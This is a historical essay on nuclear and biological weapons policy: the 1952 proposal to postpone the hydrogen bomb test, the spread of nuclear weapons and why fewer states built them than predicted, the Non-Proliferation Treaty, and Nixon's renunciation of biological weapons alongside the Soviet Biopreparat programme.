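That group was a panel on disarmament that the State Department set up in April 1952, with Vannevar Bush as another of its five members. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record that on 6 May Bush suggested telling the Soviet Union that the United States would not test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviets promised not to test one. He offered this only as an illustration of an agreement that would need no inspections. Nobody could rely on a hydrogen bomb without exploding one, and each side could detect an explosion that large from its own territory. A promise not to test would therefore be nearly as good as a promise not to have the weapon.

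John Ferguson, a State Department official, objected that an agreement without inspection would undermine the American position that disclosure and verification had to come first in any disarmament plan.

The panel nevertheless recommended postponing the test. It argued that a successful explosion would prove to the Soviets that the bomb was possible and make them try harder, and that the debris might give them clues to the design. Hydrogen bombs could also favour the Soviet side militarily, because the United States and its allies had more cities suitable as targets. Bush told Secretary of State Dean Acheson that it was improper to hold the test a few days before a presidential election and leave the winner a more dangerous world.

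Paul Nitze, who directed policy planning at the State Department, replied that the Soviets would use a ban to catch up and then break it. He doubted that detection from a distance would always be good enough, and he hoped that an American lead might frighten the Soviets into accepting disarmament. Senior officials dismissed the proposal in October, and Robert Lovett, the Secretary of Defense, suggested destroying the papers about it. Truman never saw the proposal, though he would almost certainly have refused it.

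Nitze's first objection was weaker in 1952 than it would have been in 1949. The United States now had a device almost ready to fire, so it could have answered a Soviet violation fairly quickly. The panel would have had more trouble defining a hydrogen bomb. Both countries were working on bombs that got part of their energy from fusion, so a ban would have needed a threshold for the amount of fusion or the size of the explosion.

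### How fast others followed

| Country | First fission test | First test of a full hydrogen bomb | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 4 months |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6 years 3 months |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5 years 1 month |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2 years 8 months |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months |

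*Sakharov's H-bomb (1990)*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that the Soviet Union did not test a design corresponding to Mike until three years after the Americans. Many accounts put the gap at only about ten months, which would mean that Truman decided barely in time. They count the partly thermonuclear bomb that the Soviets tested on 12 August 1953, which the article classifies as a big boosted fission bomb. York adds that it was probably less powerful than King, an American bomb with no fusion fuel that released half a megaton in November 1952.

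All five countries that had tested a fission bomb by the end of 1964 had tested a hydrogen bomb by 1968. This is strong evidence for the view that the hydrogen bomb was inevitable, but four of the five tested theirs after the American Mike test had shown that it was possible. That knowledge did not determine how quickly they developed one. France tested a fission bomb more than four years before China did, but tested a hydrogen bomb 14 months after China.

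### How independent was the Soviet design?

Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, by the historian Gennady Gorelik, dates the start of Soviet research on the hydrogen bomb to 1945, when the first intelligence about American work arrived. In the spring of 1948 Klaus Fuchs, who had also passed on the design of the atomic bomb, supplied a much more detailed report. Soviet leaders wrongly took it as proof of an intensive American effort and ordered a second team of theorists to join the work. The American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design* dates the order to June 1948, about nineteen months before Truman's decision. The new team included the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who within a few months invented the design that the Soviet Union tested in 1953. Gorelik, who wrote a biography of Sakharov, says there is no serious doubt that the design was original.

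The 1955 bomb is harder to explain. It used radiation from a fission bomb to compress the fusion fuel, which was essentially Teller and Ulam's idea. Sakharov called it the Third Idea and wrote vaguely that several people had apparently thought of it at the same time. Fuchs's report had mentioned compression by radiation, but Yakov Zeldovich, who led the first team, had read the report in 1948 without seeing the idea's importance.

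German Goncharov, a veteran of the Soviet project, believed that the clue in Fuchs's report resurfaced in 1954, after the Americans tested a bomb about forty times as powerful as the Soviet one of 1953. Thomas Reed, a former American weapons designer, suspected a second spy. Gorelik thinks that Sakharov worked out the idea himself, and that Zeldovich then recognised it as the one he had missed. Sakharov had proposed compressing his bomb with a separate atomic bomb as early as January 1949. According to a Soviet document of January 1954, both existing designs had reached their limits and the physicists had gone back to this approach. No document covers the next few months. Lev Feoktistov, a colleague of Zeldovich, thought the idea came too suddenly to be wholly Soviet. He said that no drawings or accurate data came from abroad, but that a few words might have been enough.

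Gorelik's explanation is the simplest, since the other two require either that someone rediscovered a forgotten report at the right moment or that there was a spy whom nobody has found. But even he thinks Fuchs's report contributed to the details.

The American physicists disagreed about how hard the idea was to think of. Bethe called it a stroke of genius of a kind that "does not occur in the normal development of ideas." Teller, who had most to gain from that description, thought it a fairly slight modification of what was known in 1946. If Bethe was right, the Soviets might have gone without the idea for many years. Teller's view implied that anyone who worked seriously on the problem would think of it. The record partly supports both views. Physicists in both countries left a hint of the idea unused for several years, then took it up within months of running out of other options.

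### Could the United States have waited?

York considers what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. He assumes that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint and still tested their bomb in August 1953. The Americans would have detected the test immediately and started a crash programme. In reality they took 33 months from Truman's decision to the Mike test, and the same interval would have given them a hydrogen bomb in about April 1956. York thinks better computers and the results of the booster tests might have let them finish by September 1955.

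| | First American hydrogen bomb | First Soviet hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

In the worst case the Soviets would have been about five months ahead. York argues that this lead would not have mattered, because it takes several years to turn a prototype into a large stockpile and the Americans could produce more. In the meantime the Americans would have had many fission bombs, including some with a yield of half a megaton.

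York's most probable alternative depends on Mike having helped the Soviets, by showing them that a better design existed and perhaps through its fallout. The evidence for this is thin. The Soviets probably lacked the equipment to learn much from the debris, and Gorelik finds no sign that anybody in the Soviet project in 1954 noticed how much more powerful the American bombs were. The document of January 1954 suggests that Soviet physicists changed course because their own designs had failed to improve. But York's main conclusion does not depend on a Soviet delay, because he reaches it for the worst case too. He is more open to criticism on politics, since he assumes that nobody would have panicked or exploited a Soviet lead of a few months. He should have answered Dean's worry about Western Europe more fully.

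Sakharov judged in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria already understood what the weapon could do and would have gone ahead even if the Americans had renounced it. He thought they would have taken a renunciation for a trick or a sign of weakness. The order of June 1948 supports him, since the Soviet Union was evidently not waiting for Truman to decide. It also shows how much Soviet leaders reacted to what they thought the Americans were doing. A public American statement in 1950 might have done little to reassure a government that had already mistakenly believed the Americans had an intensive programme.

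York and Sakharov can both be right, because York never claimed that Stalin would have held back. If they are, a Soviet hydrogen bomb was close to inevitable by 1950, but the United States could still have safely waited for it.

Neither government tried to negotiate a mutual agreement to refrain. McGeorge Bundy, who was secretary to the 1952 panel, wrote in The New York Review of Books that no representative of either side raised an alternative with the other, and that they may have missed a great opportunity for arms control. Sakharov dismissed Fermi and Rabi's proposal for the same reason he thought renunciation futile. His objection applies less well to the 1952 plan, because Stalin died four months after Mike. York thought American restraint might have delayed the bomb until Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who took arms control more seriously, were both in power. He put the chance of that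 well below 50 percent, but thought the possible benefit justified a small risk.

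## Why fewer countries built nuclear weapons than was predicted

By early 1963 four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and American officials expected many more to follow. In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1963) said on 21 March that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, and that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. In 1975 there were at most seven, counting India, which had tested a device but had no arsenal. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Together they have about 12,187 warheads, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026).

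Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and he expected these numbers "unless we are successful," a condition that people who quote him often leave out. He also had a forecast to draw on. According to Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara had given him a secret study a month earlier, naming eight states that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. McNamara thought many more could follow, because the cost might fall by a factor of two to five.

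Four of the eight eventually built nuclear weapons, though only China and Israel had done so by 1973. The list left out Pakistan and North Korea, both of which now have them. McNamara's study also estimated how soon various countries could test a bomb and how much they wanted one.

| Country | Years to a first test, as estimated in 1963 | Motivation, as estimated in 1963 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
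| China | 0–1 | High | Tested in 1964 |
| Canada | 1–2 | Very low | Never built one |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | Gave up its programme in the 1960s |
| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | Had weapons by the late 1960s, never acknowledged |
| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | Never built one |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | Tested in 1974 |
| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | Never built one |
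| Italy | 5–6 | Low | Never built one |
| Egypt | Over 10 | Moderate to high | Never built one |

From the first column of estimates alone, one would have expected Canada to build nuclear weapons right after China. The estimates of motivation were a better guide, although they were too high for West Germany.

American intelligence agencies were less alarmed than the president. In a June 1963 estimate, published by the Wilson Center, they expected no "widespread proliferation" over the next ten years. They thought eight countries besides France had the resources for a nuclear force, but that probably only China had started a weapons programme. They were right about the decade, though partly by luck, because India, according to Lavoy, had been secretly developing a bomb since the 1950s. In 1966 they thought South Africa would need substantial outside help to build a bomb, but it needed much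 less than they supposed. By 1982 the mood had changed again, and an intelligence estimate described the further spread of nuclear weapons as more a matter of "when rather than if".

### Two physicists and a library

Lack of knowledge held back few of the governments that wanted a bomb in the 1960s. American analysts found that nuclear know-how was spreading around the world, and in 1963 they judged the capability to make two weapons a year relatively cheap. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that obtains declassified records, has published these early estimates (National Security Archive, 2005).

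In the spring of 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory began the Nth Country Experiment to test how far published knowledge would take a newcomer. According to National Security Archive (2025), the laboratory asked two young physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The weapon had to be powerful enough that a few of them would significantly affect a small nation's foreign relations. The physicists could use the laboratory's computers, but they had to communicate with the supervising committee in writing because an experienced designer's reaction might have told them they were on the wrong track.

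The laboratory expected this to take a year. It took three, though the physicists worked part-time and put in about three person-years between them. In April 1967 they submitted their design for a hypothetical test. After they briefed Livermore, James Frank, a veteran designer there, told them it would have exploded with a force on the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. The bomb would have been too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aircraft or a lorry.

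The result strongly supports Chadwick's premises about knowledge. But unlike the scientists of 1941, the physicists knew that a bomb could work, and they could read everything published since the war about explosives, nuclear physics and reactors. They were also unusually able. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, since these were in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in physics.

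They also never had to build anything. Their report assumed that the country already had explosives plants, workshops and a supply of fissile material. It estimated that a plant to make that material would cost about $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. That is a small fraction of what the Manhattan Project cost, but a government would still have had to decide to spend it. According to the National Security Archive, the difficulty of getting fissile material is still the greatest barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

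### How many countries tried

*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored the possibility of a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen of them launched one, and ten acquired deliverable weapons. So 14 countries stopped before starting a programme, and another seven stopped before finishing. South Africa later gave up its weapons, which leaves nine countries with them.

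These numbers are inexact because researchers have to decide whether to count a secret study, a request to buy a bomb, or work on a reactor that could serve both civilian and military purposes. One announcement of Bleek's paper gives 16 programmes instead of 17, and other lists of countries that considered or started a programme run to 38. In their codebook, the political scientists Jo and Gartzke record no weapons programme for Australia, because it took part in a British project and had none of its own. They also exclude Egypt because, in their view, its ambitions never became a programme. Egypt's president had threatened to develop nuclear weapons, and according to Lavoy he asked both the Soviet Union and China for them, but they refused.

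Not all the countries that dropped out did so by choice. Germany and Japan lost the Second World War. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and war and inspections ended Iraq's programme ten years later. A count of abandoned programmes shows that countries that had the idea and wanted the weapon often did not build one, but the reasons are found only in individual cases.

### Sweden and South Africa

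Sweden was neutral, rich and close to the Soviet Union. Its defence research institute began studying the bomb in 1945, and in 1954 the country's supreme commander publicly recommended nuclear weapons. American analysts judged in the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61* (1961) that Sweden could probably explode a device by 1965 or 1966 if it decided to go ahead in 1963.

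Sweden's governing Social Democrats could not agree on whether to build a bomb. Tage Erlander, the prime minister, at first leaned towards building one, while his foreign minister, Östen Undén, and the party's women's federation opposed it. At the end of the 1950s they compromised by postponing the decision and allowing research on protection against nuclear attack, which was defined broadly enough to include some work on weapons. The armed forces saw that nuclear weapons would take money from aircraft and other conventional arms. Many officials also expected the United States to help if the Soviet Union attacked, despite Sweden's neutrality. The decision was postponed repeatedly, which had the same effect as rejecting the bomb outright, and Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

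According to Lavoy, South Africa studied "peaceful" nuclear explosions in the 1960s, began a crash weapons programme in 1973 and built six bombs for delivery by aircraft. The government ended the programme in 1989 and then dismantled the weapons and the equipment for making them. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, but President F. W. de Klerk did not publicly disclose the bombs until March 1993. International inspectors then examined the records and the sites.

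South Africa's leaders had fewer enemies to fear by 1989. Cuban troops were leaving Angola under an agreement signed in December 1988, and the Cold War was ending. The leaders also wanted to escape international isolation. But they were about to negotiate an end to white rule, and many observers suspect that they did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a government led by the African National Congress. Very few governments will ever be in that position, so other nuclear states are unlikely to follow South Africa's example for the same reasons. Still, the example shows that a state can reverse its decision to build nuclear weapons, even after it has an arsenal.

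### Why governments build or refrain

Walt Rostow, who headed policy planning at the State Department, warned against looking for a single cause. In *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation*, Rostow (1964) called the decision whether to build nuclear weapons a "complex politico-military calculus" and argued that anyone who wanted to stop their spread had to address the particular factors in each country.

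In 1996 the political scientist Scott Sagan grouped explanations of why states do or don't build nuclear weapons into three models. In the security model, states build bombs when they face a serious threat that they can't otherwise answer. The domestic model puts more weight on scientists, soldiers and politicians who want a bomb for their own reasons. In the norms model, the bomb is a symbol, which may mark a state as modern in one period and as an outcast in another. South Africa fits both the security and domestic models. Officials explained its programme by the Soviet and Cuban threat, but the early work on peaceful nuclear explosions appealed to scientists and the mining industry well before Cuban troops arrived in Angola.

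The security model has the most statistical support. Sonali Singh and Christopher Way found in 2004 that countries were more likely to seek nuclear weapons if they were economically developed, faced external threats, had no security guarantee from a great power and were poorly integrated into the world economy. Gartzke and Kroenig likewise reported in a 2014 review of later research that guarantees reduce the incentive to build. West Germany and Japan, for example, were capable of building a bomb but relied on American protection. Guarantees also give the protector a means of pressure. In the 1970s the United States pushed South Korea to abandon a weapons programme, and South Korea could not easily refuse because it depended on the United States for its defence.

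Jo and Gartzke later studied the years from 1939 to 1992 with their own data. They found that threats and technical capability influenced whether states started programmes, while threats, economic capacity and domestic politics helped explain which states acquired weapons. Countries that had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start a programme, but the treaty did not seem to have reduced proliferation worldwide, possibly because governments that had already decided against the bomb were the most willing to sign. All such studies depend on about ten successes and a couple of dozen attempts, so reclassifying Egypt or Australia could noticeably change a result.

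Researchers disagree about whether civilian nuclear power makes weapons more likely. *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examines more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation and argues that countries receiving such help are more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they face a security threat. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) finds that countries generating nuclear electricity, or building reactors to do so, were not significantly more likely to pursue weapons. The two papers measure different things, since foreign help can include research reactors, materials and training, which go to many countries that never build a power station. A country with a large nuclear power industry also has more to lose from sanctions if anyone discovers a weapons programme.

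Some programmes failed because of poor management. In 2012 the political scientist Jacques Hymans counted seven weapons programmes that began before 1970. All seven succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded, and those took about 17 years, even though the later programmes could draw on far more published knowledge. Hymans blamed leaders in states with weak institutions, who interfered with their scientists, set impossible deadlines and promoted people for loyalty. His explanation fits Iraq and Libya well. But export controls and inspections also became stricter after 1970, so bad management probably explains only part of the delay.

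Leaders who once took part in a rebellion against the state have been significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, possibly because they value independence highly and distrust allies. If so, an election or a coup can change whether a country wants the bomb even if the threats it faces stay the same.

### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The first attempt to stop the spread of nuclear weapons was much more ambitious than anything that succeeded later. In March 1946 a group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as its main scientific adviser, proposed that an international authority own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. Inspectors would not have to judge whether a national plant was peaceful, because any national plant of this kind would be illegal. A country that seized the plants on its territory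 would still need time to make bombs, so other countries would have warning.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman chose to represent the United States, presented a modified plan to the United Nations in June. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union proposed banning the weapons and destroying existing bombs first, then setting up controls. In December ten countries voted for the American plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the Security Council never adopted it.

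Neither proposal seems to have had much chance of working in 1946. Baruch asked Stalin to admit foreign inspectors and stop his own programme while the Americans kept their weapons for an unspecified time. The Soviet proposal required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in 1945, and was unlikely to give it up in return for a promise that the Americans would disarm later.

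The test ban that Kennedy wanted came into force in 1963, although it allowed underground tests. Lavoy reports that American officials considered a ban necessary but not sufficient for keeping the number of nuclear countries small. China's nuclear test in October 1964 alarmed Washington. According to Miller (2015), the United States strengthened its policy against the spread of nuclear weapons over the next four years because it feared the test would lead one country after another to build them. Other scholars think the superpowers mainly wanted to limit their allies' independence, or to stop West Germany and India in particular. These motives are compatible, since West Germany and India were two of the countries most likely to build nuclear weapons next.

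The Office of the Historian's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation* advised the U.S. government that a major effort could stop or slow the spread of nuclear weapons, but that other countries were unlikely to go without them indefinitely if the superpowers continued their arms race. The Office of the Historian's *Draft Position Paper* shows that American negotiators preferred a treaty with international inspections but would have signed one without them.

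The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which took effect in 1970, did include inspections. It differs from the Baruch Plan in several ways:

- It let the five countries that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals, so neither superpower had to trust the other to disarm.
- Countries kept their own nuclear industries, and those without weapons agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they were not diverting material to bombs.
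- In return for giving up the bomb, they received a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate towards disarmament.
- Any member can leave on three months' notice.

These terms made the treaty acceptable to almost every country, but they are unequal, and their fairness depends on a promise that the five have mostly not kept. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

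Lavoy credits American policy with slowing the spread considerably. It very probably helped, but the agencies already expected little proliferation in June 1963, before the test ban and five years before the treaty, because most capable countries did not want the bomb enough. Fewer countries built the bomb than Kennedy had warned, partly because the policies he wanted succeeded and partly because his warning was an overestimate.

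### Does the bomb only have to get cheaper?

Determinists can answer that these countries have merely been slow. In *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that the cost of achieving a new technology falls exponentially with time, so that it goes from impossible to inevitable. He thinks the Manhattan Project was so expensive because it attempted a bomb as soon as one was feasible and tried several methods at once. He expects that without the project, several countries would have built the bomb at about the same time, several years later.

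In the earlier calculation about Hiroshima, a government builds a bomb if its expected value, pV, exceeds its cost, C. Suppose the cost is now eight times the expected value but halves every ten years. The two will be equal after three halvings, or 30 years. A government that values the bomb less will take longer, but if cost is the only obstacle, every government that sees any value in the bomb will eventually build one.

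But a government that seeks the bomb also risks sanctions, the loss of an ally or an attack. If K stands for these political costs, it builds only if

pV > C + K.

Engineering progress reduces C but not K. If K alone is greater than pV, the government will not build a bomb even if the technology costs nothing. The history fits this version better. Five countries had nuclear weapons by the end of 1964, when the technology was expensive. Only five more have acquired them since, although the technology has become much cheaper, and the most recent, North Korea, first tested in 2006. Barak, who regards the technology as inevitable but not the way people use it, writes that it was "not pre-ordained" that only nine countries would have nuclear weapons 75 years after Hiroshima.

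*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, a 2014 article by the nuclear security specialist R. Scott Kemp, strengthened the determinist case. Kemp argued that small teams with modest resources had repeatedly developed centrifuges, the machines that most countries now use to enrich uranium. Export controls can slow a programme that depends on imported parts, but they have much less effect on one that makes its own. Kemp concluded that governments should pay more attention to why countries want weapons. His evidence makes technical barriers a weaker explanation for the small number of nuclear states, so political barriers must explain more of it.

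Many countries are already close to being able to build nuclear weapons. SIPRI notes that every state with a civilian nuclear industry can produce fissile material. Between 1939 and 2012, 31 countries (not quite the same 31 as in Bleek's list) developed the capacity to build nuclear weapons, but only ten built them. Some of the others may have stopped there deliberately. Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, identifies four strategies, one of which is hedging, or keeping the option open without building a bomb. The others are a dash for the bomb, building it in secret and building it under a great power's protection. A determinist can call hedging a delay, but the delay matters in practice because a country that needs a year to build a bomb has none to use in the meantime.

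A better determinist reply than falling costs is that Chadwick's argument holds even if only one country builds the bomb. West Germany and Japan could do without a bomb because the United States had one, and Sweden probably relied on American protection too, to a lesser extent. Their restraint shows that most capable states may refrain when others are armed, but it gives little reason to think that every state would have refrained if nobody had the bomb.

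### Whether the skill can be lost

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two sociologists of science, challenged the assumption that a technology can only become easier to build. In a 1995 article based partly on interviews with American weapons designers, they argued that building nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by practice and pass on in person. Designers learn judgement by having senior colleagues criticise their proposals. If everyone stopped designing weapons for long enough, those skills would disappear with the people who had them. A later generation would have to reinvent the bomb, even if it had the old documents.

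When Frank presented the Nth Country Experiment, he similarly said that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about a bomb, but that understanding was much harder to transfer. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war, yet Britain still took nearly six years to test a bomb after deciding to build one in January 1947. In the 2000s, US officials needed more of a classified material for a warhead and found that they no longer knew how to make it, because they had kept few records and nearly all the experienced staff had left. Recovering the process took years and tens of millions of dollars.

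But they did recover it. Dobson and Selden had also produced a workable design without help from anyone who had made a bomb, although they never faced the practical problems of manufacture. Even if every designer retired, everybody would still know that nuclear weapons work, and the fissile material would still exist. SIPRI estimates world stocks in 2025 at about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 565 tonnes of separated plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi give good reason to expect a long delay before anyone could rearm after general disarmament, but much less reason to think that the loss would be permanent. All nine nuclear states currently have designers at work.

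### The position in 2026

Nuclear weapons are becoming more important again, although the number of countries that have them has not changed. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that military stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads during 2025. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, but in May its members ended their review conference without an agreed final document for the third time in a row (SIPRI, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026).

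Iran belongs to the treaty, but by June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, by the IAEA's estimate, and no convincing civilian use for it. That month Israel attacked Iran, and the United States joined in bombing its nuclear facilities. American officials had considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in the early 1960s, and proposed doing so with the Soviet Union, but decided that the risks were too great. The attacks on Iran damaged its facilities but also led to the end of the IAEA's continuous monitoring. SIPRI argues that the attacks therefore undermined their own goal, and that they showed how vulnerable countries without nuclear weapons are to those that have them. Some governments may decide that coming close to building a weapon is too dangerous, while others may conclude that having nuclear weapons would protect them, since nobody has bombed North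 Korea, which has about 60 warheads.

American promises to defend allies are the restraint on the spread of nuclear weapons with the best statistical support, and SIPRI reports that they are losing credibility. Several European countries, including Germany, said in 2025 that they wanted nuclear arrangements with France and Britain in addition to those with the United States. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in France's arsenal and said that talks had begun. Sweden campaigned for nuclear disarmament for decades, but a SIPRI researcher told the German broadcaster DW that its policy has changed drastically since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and Sweden joined NATO. These governments are looking for another nuclear power to protect them, which is a much smaller step than building their own bombs. If France and Britain cannot offer enough protection, these governments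 may have to reconsider the decision not to build bombs, which most of them made when they could count on the United States.

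## Weapons that were possible and then given up

Most governments that decided against nuclear weapons did so before they had any. The United States, by contrast, had already tested and stockpiled biological weapons, which use bacteria, viruses or other living agents to cause disease. It had been developing them for about a quarter of a century when President Richard Nixon renounced them in November 1969, without waiting for any other country to do the same.

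### The American programme and Nixon's decision

The American biological weapons programme began during the Second World War. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) lists its main sites as a laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, a testing ground at Dugway in Utah, and a factory at Pine Bluff in Arkansas, which made the agents and loaded them into bombs and spray tanks. By the time Nixon ended the programme, trials in the 1960s, some of them over the Pacific, had persuaded many people in it that the weapons could work over large areas.

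Nixon's secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, had asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons that spring, according to the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide to the decision papers. Nixon called it the first thorough review of the subject at the presidential level. He recalled that the subject had been practically taboo during his eight years on the National Security Council under Eisenhower.

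Nixon's advisers gave several reasons for stopping. Disease takes days to act, depends on the weather and can spread to one's own side, so commanders could not count on it. The United States could already answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, also argued that biological weapons are cheap compared with nuclear ones, so a rich country with a nuclear arsenal gains little from them and loses a good deal if American research shows poorer countries how to make them. Politically, renouncing germ warfare was also an easy way to answer some critics. Thousands of sheep had died near Dugway in 1968 after a nerve gas test, and the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam was drawing protests at home and abroad. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive capability, but Laird did not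 back them.

In his *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), Nixon said that biological warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. He announced that the United States would give up all biological weapons, lethal or incapacitating, and limit its biological research to defence. He kept chemical weapons for retaliation but promised not to use them first. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which put the decision into effect, told officials to stop using the phrase "chemical and biological warfare" and to refer instead to a chemical warfare programme and a biological research programme. In February 1970 Nixon extended the renunciation to toxins, the poisons that living things produce, after officials had disagreed about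 whether to class them as chemical or biological weapons.

The reasoning behind the decision resembles that of Oppenheimer's committee, which argued in 1949 that the existing stock of atomic bombs made a hydrogen bomb unnecessary for reprisals. Truman rejected that reasoning, and Nixon accepted it for a weapon that his armed forces wanted much less. Meselson also argued that a country's own programme can make a weapon easier for others to copy, a risk that is missed by simply comparing the weapon's value with what it costs to build. The Soviet programme supports his argument. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, writes that Soviet scientists learned from two books by a leading figure in the American wartime programme, and that nearly every line of their research after 1972 followed one already visible in the American work.

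### A treaty without inspections

Britain, which had abandoned its own biological weapons, had proposed a treaty against them in August 1969. Only Canada had supported the proposal by the time Nixon endorsed it. The Soviet Union objected at first, because negotiators had always dealt with chemical and biological weapons together, but it changed its position in 1971. The United States and the Soviet Union then settled the final text. They dropped two important parts of the British draft, its ban on research and its provision for on-site inspections.

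The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It prohibits countries from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or transferring biological weapons, but it does not provide for inspections. This was a more serious weakness than it would have been in the ban on hydrogen bomb tests that Vannevar Bush suggested in 1952. Other countries can detect a huge explosion from a distance, but a biological weapons laboratory gives off no such signal and can look just like a vaccine institute from outside. The American government could accept this risk more easily because it had already given up its biological weapons and did not intend to return to them if the Soviet Union cheated.

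### What the Soviet Union did instead

The Soviet biological weapons programme dated from 1928. By then, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, disease had caused more Russian casualties than weapons in each of the country's three previous wars, and there had been 20 to 30 million cases of typhus between 1918 and 1922. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* notes that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 was no obstacle because it banned only the use of such weapons. Fear of a rival's programme, which explains much of the history of the atomic bomb, does not explain how the Soviet programme started. According to Leitenberg, neither Germany nor the United States was an enemy at the time, and no other country had a biological weapons programme, though France had done some research earlier in the 1920s.

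At the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, the Communist Party's Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme. The new programme was to use genetic engineering, then just emerging, to make germs better suited to war. It grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, many of them under Biopreparat, an organisation that was civilian only in name. Seven or eight factories could produce thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest and most sophisticated programme of its kind. Its results were modest for its size. In 1990 the stockpile still contained only strains that had not been genetically modified, and the delivery systems could reach no part of the United States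 except Alaska. The likely targets were Europe and China.

Zilinskas explains the decision partly by the threats Soviet leaders perceived and partly by the way the Soviet military acquired weapons. He also stresses the ambitions of Soviet biologists. Their field had fallen far behind the West's, and they saw that offering genetic engineering to the armed forces was the surest way to get money for it. Leitenberg similarly argues that a small group of senior scientists, staff officers and arms industry officials kept the programme going. This is close to Sagan's domestic model of why states build nuclear weapons.

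In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, and at least 66 people died. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. The American government said in 1980 that it suspected a military accident, but it had no proof, and several American scientists, including Meselson, found the meat story plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson took a team to the city to investigate. In 1994 they reported that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military facility at the beginning of April, and that farm animals had died further along the same line. The leak showed that the military was handling dangerous amounts of anthrax in a large city seven years after the treaty was signed. It was the best clue outsiders had for a decade, but by itself it could not prove that the purpose was offensive, since the treaty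 allows defensive research.

### Did Soviet officials believe that the Americans had stopped?

Soviet officials had some reason to doubt Nixon's sincerity. From 1965 the FBI and the army ran an operation to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969 they used a double agent to pass on the false claim that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The CIA and the National Security Council learned of the operation only in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year.

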